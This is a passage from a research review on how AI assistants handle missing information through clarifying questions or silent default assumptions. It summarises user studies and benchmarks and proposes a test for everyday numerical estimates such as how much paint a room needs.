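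### Mistakes close to the question

Nearly all of the extra tolerance for mistakes fell on topics that the assistant had asked about. Each answer had a paragraph for each of three topics, and the assistant asked about only two of them. That let Zheng and colleagues compare mistakes on the two kinds of topic:

| | No questions | Mistake on a topic not asked about | Mistake on a topic asked about |
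|---|---|---|---|
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the mistake | 38% | 37% | 23% |

People caught mistakes on topics the assistant hadn't asked about roughly as often as people who had answered no questions. Each planted mistake appeared equally often on topics the assistant had asked about and topics it hadn't, so the difference between the two can't be because some mistakes were easier to spot.

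Feeling understood may explain this. In Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, a question and its reply give both sides evidence that they understand each other well enough to go on. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people then treat the whole topic as settled, although they have settled only the preference. For example, someone with £40 to spend might ask how much paint to buy, tell the assistant when asked that they want two coats, and get a recommendation for two tins at £25 each. The total is £10 over budget, but the budget is easy to forget because the answer mentions the two coats, which looks like proof that the assistant listened.

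Several results fit this explanation. People who had answered questions said they had fewer requirements to keep track of and less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant, however, was not significantly higher, so they seem to have relaxed about this particular task rather than about the assistant. (Most of them agreed that the questions had made them trust the answer more, which shows how little such self-reports can be relied on.)

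But the paragraphs on those topics were also based on the person's own choice, while the other paragraph was based on a random one. People may read a paragraph faster when it recommends what they wanted, whether or not they were asked a question first. The study can't separate these explanations. A follow-up could, by learning people's preferences some time beforehand and using them without asking again.

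Even participants who later said they had noticed the specific problem left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, and those who had only suspected something left it unchanged 90% of the time. These results suggest that the 60% chance of noticing a wrong assumption, used earlier to compare asking with stating, may be too high. People named at most 38% of the mistakes here, although none of these mistakes was labelled as an assumption.

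Mistakes are probably even harder to catch when the user has to look something up to notice them. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a claim that contradicted its source. A wrong coverage figure in a paint estimate is like the second mistake, because the user has to check the tin to find it.

Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant show which requirements it has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions, and that it check its own work more carefully on the topics it asked about. They didn't test either idea. They also warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people check it even less.

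### Questions about people's own health

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had people bring their own health questions to assistants built at Google. These people had a personal stake in the answers, unlike the participants in the experiment with the apartment and the earbuds. The study included three rounds of interviews and one larger comparison, with 163 participants in all.

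In the first round, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two assistants. One answered at once and then asked questions, and the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the one that asked first. One participant said it was more like talking to a doctor and that they felt more confident in an assistant that asked for more information first. The sample is tiny, but this is a rare direct comparison of the two approaches.

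Users may not reply to a question that comes with an answer. In the second round, the assistant gave longer answers and put its questions in less predictable places, and only one person in ten replied to the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical and meant to be considered alone. Yet participants said they valued the long answers. Users could similarly miss an offer to recalculate a paint estimate for one coat if it came at the end of a page about primer and rollers.

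The researchers then tried putting the questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a second column beside it. Six of twelve people preferred this layout, and four preferred a single column, one of whom found it less confusing. Everyone wanted the answer visible from the start rather than hidden behind a button.

In the final comparison, 130 people used both this two-column assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The two-column assistant asked specific questions in 88% of its opening replies, and the ordinary version did so in 8%. People were more satisfied with the two-column assistant on five of six measures, including how helpful it was and how well it fitted their situation. When they compared the two directly, they preferred it on four measures but were neutral about which was easier or more efficient to use, which helped them more in reaching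 their goal, and which they would choose next time.

The effect of asking first on conversation length seems to have depended on the type of request. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were longer with the assistant that asked (5.0 turns against 3.3). Those on other health topics were shorter (3.4 against 4.4), though this difference could be chance. A question can draw out details the user knows but may not think to mention, such as whether a rash itches. Someone who wants to know what a vaccine protects against has fewer such details to add.

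The two assistants differed in both layout and behaviour, so the study doesn't show how much the questions contributed on their own. It also measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether they got correct information. This matters because Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied but also accepted more mistakes.

### When people would rather have an answer

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) found less enthusiasm for questions. They showed 50 people messages that others had sent to chatbots, each with three possible replies, and collected 230 sets of judgements. The replies were a direct answer, a routine question about the task, and a *curiosity-oriented* question, the researchers' term for one that invites the user to examine reasons, assumptions or alternatives. For someone afraid of regretting a career change, a curiosity-oriented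 question might be "Which parts of your current job would be hardest to give up?"

Participants mostly preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. They more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would keep them thinking about the topic. They were most open to questions after a request for advice or for help with creative work or research, and less open after a request for an explanation. A request for the number of litres of paint a job needs is probably closer to a request for an explanation, although the study had no category for requests like this.

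The researchers counted a question as useful if it made people curious, seemed appropriate to ask and wasn't a burden. By that standard, there was clear agreement that the curiosity-oriented question was useful for 18 of 93 messages and not useful for 39. But when they told a small GPT-5 model to ask questions if needed, it asked a question in 96% of 80 similar cases. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that "ask if needed" is a poor instruction for a model that can't identify when a question is needed.

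This is also close to the missing test of whether raters who see a single reply rate questions lower. The participants never saw the better answer that might have followed a question, and they preferred the reply that was already complete. The test is imperfect because the direct answer always came first in the list, many of the messages may already have included every necessary fact, and the routine questions could be weak. The one in the published example asks whether the user would like a straightforward answer, and hardly anyone would prefer that question to the answer itself.

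### Good and poor questions in search

Research on search engines suggests the quality of the question matters more than whether the system asks. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people research topics such as a trip to Bellevue, Washington. Some used a plain search page, and others saw questions above the results, which they could answer with a click or ignore. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with a list of places, while a poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

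| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Positive about helpfulness | Correct results saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 22% | 1.9 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 50% | 1.7 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% | 2.0 |
| One with every search, of mixed quality | 3.17 to 3.32 | 52 to 62% | 1.2 to 1.4 |

Asking every time slowed people down, while showing only good questions and asking nothing otherwise gave the best results on all three measures. The paper marks none of the satisfaction differences as significant, and people who saw only poor questions worked slightly faster than those who saw none, so the table is better evidence for the overall pattern than for any single row. It was also hard to make up for a poor first question, as satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one, compared with 3.33 where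 it followed another good one.

An earlier and larger study by some of the same researchers had less favorable results. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions improved both satisfaction and search performance, but that middling and poor ones did harm, so it may be better not to ask at all. People's use of the questions also depended on how difficult the task seemed and how good the search results already were.

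These experiments were controlled partly because clicks are hard to interpret. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), which used a search engine's logs, treats clicks as an incomplete sign of satisfaction because several parts of a results page can give people what they need.

People also notice differences between assistants' questions in other tasks, such as coding. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), users compared questions from two coding assistants. 68% favoured the new assistant's questions as more precise and focused, and 45% favoured them for how well they fitted the context. The strength of the preference is unclear because the paper gives the effect size for precision as 0.61 in one place and above 0.8 in another.

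### How many questions people will answer, and how well

People will answer many questions if each takes only a moment and they can see progress. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed people a product, removed it from the screen, and had them find it again by answering the system's questions with "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each reply, the system updated a page of sixteen product pictures. For one group, it secretly replaced wrong replies with right ones, while for the other it used every reply as given.

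| | Wrong replies corrected | Replies taken at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, on average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Wrong replies | 17% | 12% |
| "Not sure" | 10% | 10% |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

A reply took about seven seconds. The averages are well above the three to five questions people answered in the image-making study described earlier, but a few very long sessions raise them. The medians were 7 and 14, and about half of the first group said they would be willing to answer six to ten. The participants were also paid workers with a definite target, so someone who only wants to buy paint would probably give up sooner.

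The wrong replies are more worrying than the fatigue. Roughly one reply in six to eight contradicted the product's description, even though people had read it moments earlier and 98% of the first group called the questions easy. A small set of questions drew most of the errors, so unclear wording was probably much of the cause. When the system treated the wrong replies as correct, people had to answer nearly twice as many questions and more of them got tired. An assistant helping with paint can go wrong in the same way if it asks whether the walls are "porous" and the user guesses. Repeating the reply in the answer ("for porous walls, as you said") at least gives the user another chance to catch the mistake.

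Typed replies take more effort than clicks, and they don't always improve the result. Tix and Binsted, in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, ran a pilot in which GPT-3.5 asked three open questions before it wrote a letter, an email or another short document. Eight people tried it fourteen times in all. The questions didn't annoy them, but about half preferred the version written without their replies. Sessions lasted from 6 to 42 minutes, depending mostly on how much people typed.

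The participants liked questions that made them think of something new. They saw little point in being asked for their name or organisation, because the other version left a labelled blank they could fill in later. A number can have a labelled blank too, as in "3.4 litres for each coat".

The studies that had people use a system with questions differed in too many ways for their results to be lined up directly:

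| Study | Questions | How people replied | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Two, before the answer | Chose one of two options | Invented decisions |
| Sayres and colleagues, final study | Throughout, beside an answer | Typed | Their own health question |
| Zou and colleagues, web search | Optional, above the results | Clicked one of up to five options | Assigned searches |
| Zou and colleagues, products | As many as people would answer | Yes, no or not sure | Assigned products |
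| Tix and Binsted | Three, before the document | Typed | A document of their choice |

People seem more patient when the problem is their own and they can't easily judge which details matter, as with the symptoms. But none of these experiments changed only the stakes, or compared the same question with options and with a blank box. They also provide little evidence about expertise. The closest is from the second round of health interviews, where those who preferred the ordinary assistant mostly felt their question didn't need narrowing down.

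Unlike a blank box, a list of options can show beginners what the choice involves. Each option in Zheng and colleagues' study listed a benefit and a drawback. Someone who has never painted a room can answer a question like "One coat, which is cheaper but may let a darker colour show through, or two?"

### Asking compared with stating an assumption

No published experiment with users appears to have compared asking a question with stating what the assistant assumed, for numerical requests or any other kind. Zheng and colleagues compared asking with answering straight away, but didn't test stating assumptions. Lin and colleagues tested both asking and stating, but a model judged the results and no users took part.

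Kazemitabaar and colleagues' data-analysis study supplies part of the missing comparison, because it tested visible, editable assumptions against an ordinary chat. People missed somewhat fewer errors when they could see the assumptions. Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted more errors after answering questions. But the first difference could be chance, and the two studies used different tasks, different kinds of error and very different participants (experienced programmers in one, the general public in the other), so they don't show that stating assumptions keeps people alert or that asking makes them relax.

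Researchers could test this by adding a third group to Zheng and colleagues' design, who would get answers that begin with something like "Assuming you'll fit the lock yourself". The result is hard to predict. Readers who see a stated assumption know that the matter is still open, so they might look more closely at the delivery date. The assumption might also make the answer seem careful, and so have the same effect as a question.

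Such a test would still need a version in which the user asks for a number. The existing scenarios include limits on rent and on the cost of a dinner with booking fees, but in them the assistant recommends an arrangement, which the user can check against the request. Someone told to buy 7 litres of paint has nothing in their request to check that figure against.

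## How can silent defaults be measured?

A benchmark usually compares an assistant's answer with a single reference answer. For the bedroom, that might be 6.7 litres, enough for two coats on the walls. An assistant that silently assumes two coats then scores the same as one that asked first. If the benchmark's author had one coat in mind, the silent assistant scores zero for the same behaviour. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the user had a chance to correct the assumption.

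*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, September 2026) exposed this problem by giving each question two correct answers, one for a *default* reading that a non-expert might assume and one for an intended reading that only the simulated user knows. The benchmark has 173 questions about company accounts, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment (the default) and $46.75 billion for the whole company (the intended reading).

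When GPT-4o answered these questions with passages from the companies' filings, 37.0% of its answers matched the default, 12.1% matched the intended reading, and about half matched neither. A conventional benchmark that recorded only the default as correct would have given GPT-4o about three times the score. The ratio was smaller for GPT-5, which matched the default in 10.4% of cases and the intended reading in 6.4%.

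People who write reference answers have silent defaults too. Five annotators read each question and passage without the hidden context and recorded the answer they would treat as correct. They chose the default reading 66% of the time and the intended reading 34%, and reported noticing a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases.

The same thing happens outside finance. On 200 general questions from AmbigQA, GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer 84% of the time but matched the one reading chosen as the target only 39% of the time. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a direct answer can match an unstated target only by luck.

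### What FinInteract's low scores mean

Five models answered 90 to 95% of the questions correctly when Wang and colleagues told them which reading the user intended. When the models had to find this out by asking, none exceeded 28.9% in the full-scale runs, though Claude Sonnet 5 reached 44% in a pilot with 50 questions. The models could evidently find the right figure once the question was clear.

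But GPT-5 and GPT-4o each asked something about nearly every question, so the gap doesn't show that they failed to ask. In 87% of GPT-4o's errors in these conversations, it still declined to give a figure after the user had replied, for instance by requesting the exact period. Qwen3.5-35B scored 28.9% when it could ask, down from 35.8% with the documents alone. Forcing GPT-5 to ask four questions cut its score from 20.2% to 1.5%.

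Some of the difficulty comes from how the researchers built the benchmark. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini made ten attempts at each candidate question without the hidden context, and the researchers dropped the question if two or more attempts found the intended answer and reading. This filter lowers scores for models that don't ask, especially OpenAI's, but it can't explain much of the result because 98.5% of the questions that reached it passed. A more important cause is that every question's intended reading differs from the default, so a model that always makes the most natural assumption will fail, even if that assumption would suit most real users.

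The choice of default is also sometimes doubtful. Someone who asks for Meta's operating income probably wants the figure for the whole company, but the benchmark treats that figure as the hidden one.

The simulated user could answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A real user asked "Which figure do you want?" could reply "the whole company". GPT-5-mini kept asking open questions like that and scored zero. It still scored zero on 50 questions when the simulated user could answer freely, so the restriction wasn't the main cause of its failure. Wang and colleagues report this check only for GPT-5-mini.

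People found the task hard too. Two annotators who knew finance could ask one yes-or-no question before answering, and they got 30% of 50 questions right. Choosing at random between the two candidate figures in the passage would have scored about 50%. On the Chinese questions, they gave the default answer 72% of the time even after asking.

Two omissions matter more for everyday estimates. All 173 questions are ambiguous, so the benchmark can't detect a model that also asks for clarification when a question is clear. Wang and colleagues call matched clear questions the most important addition. The scoring also gives no credit for a stated assumption. An answer of "$62.87 billion for the Family of Apps segment" is marked wrong, just as the bare figure is, although the label would let a reader see the mismatch and correct it.

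The paper names a condition in which the model lists every reading with its answer, but reports no result for that condition. The result would have shown how much a conditional answer can achieve without a clarifying question. It might have depended heavily on answer length, because the typical question had four plausible readings and 45 of the questions had twelve.

### Whether an AI judge can catch them

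Writing two reference answers for every question takes a lot of work, which could be avoided if an AI judge could recognise a silent default by reading the answer. Yadav and colleagues tested whether a judge could do this on 162 answers from their first mutual-fund study, in which models had a single record with an unclear label. In 44 answers, the model had mislabelled the figure, for instance by calling a change in assets a net inflow. Another 52 were silent readings of vague questions, where the figure was right under one reading but the answer didn't mention the others.

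The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, and the researchers varied what it could see. The field definitions explained what each figure in the data measured.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Mislabels named, of 44 | Wrong answers to vague questions passed, of 70 | Acceptable answers rejected, of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 14 | 4 | 15 |
| Intended reading and data | 17 | 28 | 15 |
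| Intended reading, data and field definitions | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| Data | 23 | 48 | 15 |
| Data and field definitions | 40 | 42 | 17 |

The last row is the most realistic, because a judge checking real conversations doesn't know what the user meant. With the field definitions, the judge in that row named 40 of the 44 mislabels. But it passed 42 of the 52 silent readings and rejected more than a quarter of the acceptable answers.

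The judge wasn't exactly wrong to pass answers that chose one reading without saying so. If someone asks what a fund returned without specifying which return they mean, any of its returns answers the question as worded, and the judge's instructions didn't require the answer to state which one it was giving. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding that requirement or supplying a reference answer for every reading, but they tested neither.

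The second row shows that checking answers against their sources can let more wrong answers through. When given the data without definitions, the judge passed 28 wrong answers to vague questions instead of 4, perhaps because the data confirmed that the figure was genuine. A simpler check, which only confirmed that every quoted percentage appeared in the data, passed 31 of 35 misleading answers about monthly investments.

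### Removing a fact and repeating the task

A researcher can test whether a fact matters by removing it and seeing what happens, instead of asking a judge. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *LHAW* with tasks for AI agents, such as office work and code repair. They removed one or two details from complete instructions and had agents attempt each shortened task several times. In one example, the agent has to format a spreadsheet but isn't told that the header should be sky blue.

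They then sorted the omissions by how the attempts ended:

| Class | Result without the detail |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeed, and the attempts end differently |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeds |
| New task | Every attempt ends in the same wrong result, which a judging model accepts as an answer to the shortened request |

The published set has 285 shortened tasks from the first three classes. Pu and colleagues discard the last class because removing a detail sometimes leaves a request that is complete but different. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "Find all users", which an agent can carry out correctly without knowing the age range.

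For estimates, that rule could discard the cases of interest. Suppose the original request asked for one coat of paint, and the shortened one doesn't mention coats. If some attempts give 3.4 litres and others 6.7, the omission is divergent. If every attempt gives 6.7, they are all wrong, but "6.7 litres" looks like a good answer to the shortened request. The benchmark would then leave out the most consistent silent default. Pu and colleagues tell the judging model to reject answers that rely on anything not in the request, but the judge sees only the final replies and can't tell from a bare number what was assumed. In their office tasks, 18 of 233 candidates fell into this class.

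"Benign" means only that the agents' default matched the detail the researchers had removed, but another user might want something else.

The benign tasks are still useful because they provide a control that FinInteract lacks: requests that don't require a question. On the 20 benign tasks in one of the benchmarks, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 95% when it couldn't ask questions and 85% when it could. That difference is two tasks and may be chance, but this kind of comparison would reveal an assistant that asks too much.

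How researchers remove a detail also affects the result. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of the office tasks when the detail was deleted and 19.2% when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages agents to guess confidently, while a deletion can make the gap easier to notice. A benchmark that only deletes details may therefore overestimate how often assistants notice gaps in ordinary, vaguely worded requests.

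### Giving the judge a particular user

A default can suit some users and not others, so another approach is to judge the same answer on behalf of different people. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) represents the missing context as follow-up questions with possible replies. One of the requests is close to an everyday estimate: "How long will it take for a child to speak with therapy?" The follow-up questions cover the diagnosis, the child's age and how often the child has therapy.

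Malaviya and colleagues collected 1,881 requests that three models all labeled as missing context, and had the models write questions about that context and sets of replies. Human reviewers considered about 76% of the questions important and about 75% of the sets of replies complete. The researchers then compared the usual arrangement, in which neither the answering model nor the judge is given any information about the user, with one in which only the judge is and one in which both are.

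The second arrangement can reveal defaults. The model answers the bare request, and the judge checks whether the answer suits a child of one, a child of five, and so on. The users it suits best are, in effect, the model's default. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues' 2025 summary, also titled *Contextualized Evaluations*, reports that default answers tended to suit Western users, high-income users, and users with a basic rather than an expert understanding of the topic. Human and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this, and the models date from 2024.

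Context could also reverse the ranking of two models. It raised agreement between the judges by 3 to 10 percentage points, which suggests that judges without context disagree partly because they imagine different users.

The method works best on long answers. A judge can tell that an itinerary full of expensive hotels won't suit a traveller on a tight budget. An answer of "about 7 litres" has no such details, so a judge acting for someone who wants one coat of paint has to calculate the right amount and compare.

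### When every run agrees

If an assistant lacks a fact, its repeated answers might be expected to vary, and that variation could serve as a measure. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) takes this idea from statistics. Statisticians with gaps in their data often fill each gap several times with different plausible values and repeat the analysis. The spread of the results shows how much the missing data matter. By analogy, a model's answers should vary more as it loses information.

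van Buuren tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 400 questions about short passages, cutting each passage to 50%, 30%, 10% and none of its length. The model answered each question ten times at every stage. Entropy, the measure of spread that IntentSim uses, rose as the passages got shorter. The share of runs that gave the most common answer was a poorer guide. On the questions that depended most on the passage, accuracy fell to 5%, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the runs on average.

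The *resolution ratio* measures how much of the spread a piece of context removes:

ρ = (H₀ − H) / H₀

Here H₀ is the entropy without the context and H is the entropy with it. The ratio is set to zero if H₀ is zero or if the context increases the entropy. For example, suppose seven of ten runs of the paint question assume two coats and three assume one, with everything else the same. H₀ is 0.88 bits. If the user specifies the number of coats and every run agrees, H is zero and the ratio is 1, so the missing number of coats accounted for all the variation.

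If all ten runs assume two coats, H₀ and the ratio are both zero, and the number of coats looks irrelevant. van Buuren found this pattern in 41 of the 400 questions. In one question, "AFC" meant the American Football Conference, as the accompanying passage on American football made clear. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini gave the Asian football body in every run. Judged only by the spread of answers, those 41 questions look the same as the 54 that the model answered correctly from memory every time.

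A much larger study shows how far agreement can be from accuracy. In November 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open-weight models. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

error = model's overall bias + error shared by all its runs on that question + error of the single run

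The second part dominated. For the median model, it accounted for 90.6% of the variation in errors, with the third part making up the rest. If ρ now stands for that share, N answers from the same model are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers are therefore worth about 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have fallen by 74 to 79% if the runs had erred in both directions on each question.

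Other ways of combining or varying the answers didn't help much either. When five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread fell by 93% but the shared error hardly changed. More random sampling roughly quadrupled the spread in four models but changed their average error by only about 1%. Different models shared errors too, so thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

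Fortuna and Bertalanič don't identify the cause. The models may have learned the same wrong facts, or the wording of a question may have misled them all. Silent defaults probably explain little of the error, because a typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 70, while assuming the wrong number of coats changes an estimate by a factor of two. The models were also fairly small and had their reasoning modes turned off. Still, the study shows that consistent answers can all be wrong in the same way, so getting "about 7 litres" thirty times for the paint question is no evidence that the number of coats doesn't matter. The tester has to change the number of coats and see whether the answer changes.

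### A proposed test for everyday estimates

These methods can be combined into a test for requests that have a known formula. The test proposed below has not been tried on any assistant, and the replies in it are invented.

The test starts with a request that leaves out only a few facts: "My bedroom is 4 by 3 metres and 2.4 metres high. How many litres of paint do I need? It comes in 5-litre tins." The tester lists plausible values for each missing fact and calculates the answer for every combination. This gives a reference answer for each reading of the request, as Yadav and colleagues recommend.

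| Litres needed | 8 m² a litre | 10 m² a litre | 12 m² a litre | 16 m² a litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coat, walls | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| One coat, walls and ceiling | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Two coats, walls | 8.4 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Two coats, walls and ceiling | 11.4 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

The tester then gives the assistant the request in a fresh chat and looks up its answer in the table. The figure of 6.7 litres appears there only once, so an assistant that gives it has probably assumed two coats, no ceiling and 10 square metres a litre, whether or not it says so.

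An answer of 4.2 litres appears twice. It could be one coat of a paint that covers 8 square metres a litre, or two coats of a paint that covers 16. This matters because the two sets of assumptions put the user at risk in different ways:

| Values that give 4.2 litres | Changes that would require a second tin |
|---|---|
| One coat, 8 m² a litre | A second coat, or painting the ceiling |
| Two coats, 16 m² a litre | Lower coverage, or painting the ceiling |

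The assistant should have mentioned the number of coats in the first case and the coverage in the second. A reader can't tell from the figure in the reply alone which one it left out.

To find out how many coats the assistant assumed, the tester repeats the request in another fresh chat and adds "two coats". If the answer doubles from 4.2 litres to 8.4, the assistant had assumed one coat, and if it stays the same, two. This works only if the other assumptions stay the same, but an assistant might choose a different kind of paint for a single coat. The tester can check for this by fixing the coverage in a third chat. If the answer rises only part of the way, say to 6 litres, the default may still be affecting the calculation, as it did when food models received an exact weight.

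Rounding and forgotten parameters create more overlaps. "About 7 litres" could be the 6.7 in the table, the only entry it fits, or it could be 7.1 litres, which is what two coats on the walls and ceiling take at 12 square metres a litre if the assistant subtracts 3 square metres for the door and window. When the reply shows its working, the tester should use that as well as the number. Yadav and colleagues had a similar problem with one fund whose two plans had nearly the same return, so they scored those answers by the plan named, not the figure.

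Once the tester knows which values the assistant adopted, the replies can be scored on four things.

A parameter counts as **material** if another plausible value would change the number of tins. For an answer of 6.7 litres, the material parameters are the number of coats and the coverage, as in the earlier ranking.

**Disclosure.** The score is the share of material parameters whose adopted value appears in the reply. This is finer than labelling a whole reply as Ask, Assume or Unaware:

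| Reply | Material parameters disclosed |
|---|---|
| "6.7 litres, so two tins." | 0 of 2 |
| "6.7 litres for two coats, so two tins." | 1 of 2 |
| "6.7 litres for two coats at 10 square metres a litre, so two tins." | 2 of 2 |
| "6.7 litres for one coat, so two tins." | 0 of 2, and the stated value doesn't fit the number |

The last reply would be correct only if a litre of paint covered just 5 square metres. It resembles the mislabelled fund figures, and a judge who checked only whether it mentioned coats would give it credit. When a reply asks a question instead of giving a number, it has no default to disclose, so the tester records which material parameters it asks about.

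**Correction.** The tester replies "Actually, just one coat" and checks the new figure. If the first answer was 6.7 litres, the new one should be about 3.4. Any other figure means the assistant ignored the correction, miscalculated or changed another assumption. The tester should repeat this for each material parameter, including those the assistant didn't disclose.

The test should also count needless questions, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by asking about everything. Some requests should therefore be complete, and others should lack only a fact that can't affect the purchase. For example, if a user who is buying paint specifies two coats and a coverage of 10 square metres a litre, only the ceiling is missing, and a question about it is needless.

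Reporting the four results separately is better than adding them up. A total would require deciding how bad a needless question is compared with an undisclosed assumption, which depends on the user's circumstances, such as how far they live from the shop.

Each request also needs to be tested in many fresh chats, because an assistant may disclose an assumption in one chat but not in the next. Yadav and colleagues calculate that even if an agent makes no mistakes in 20 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 16%.

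The test measures whether users can see a default, not whether the default is good. To judge that, a tester would have to find out how many people who ask the paint question want one coat and how many want two. The test also needs a formula, which many estimates don't have. A tester can't draw up the table for "How big an emergency fund do I need?", but can still add one fact at a time in fresh chats. If the figure falls when the tester adds that they rent their home, the assistant had probably included repairs that only an owner would pay for.
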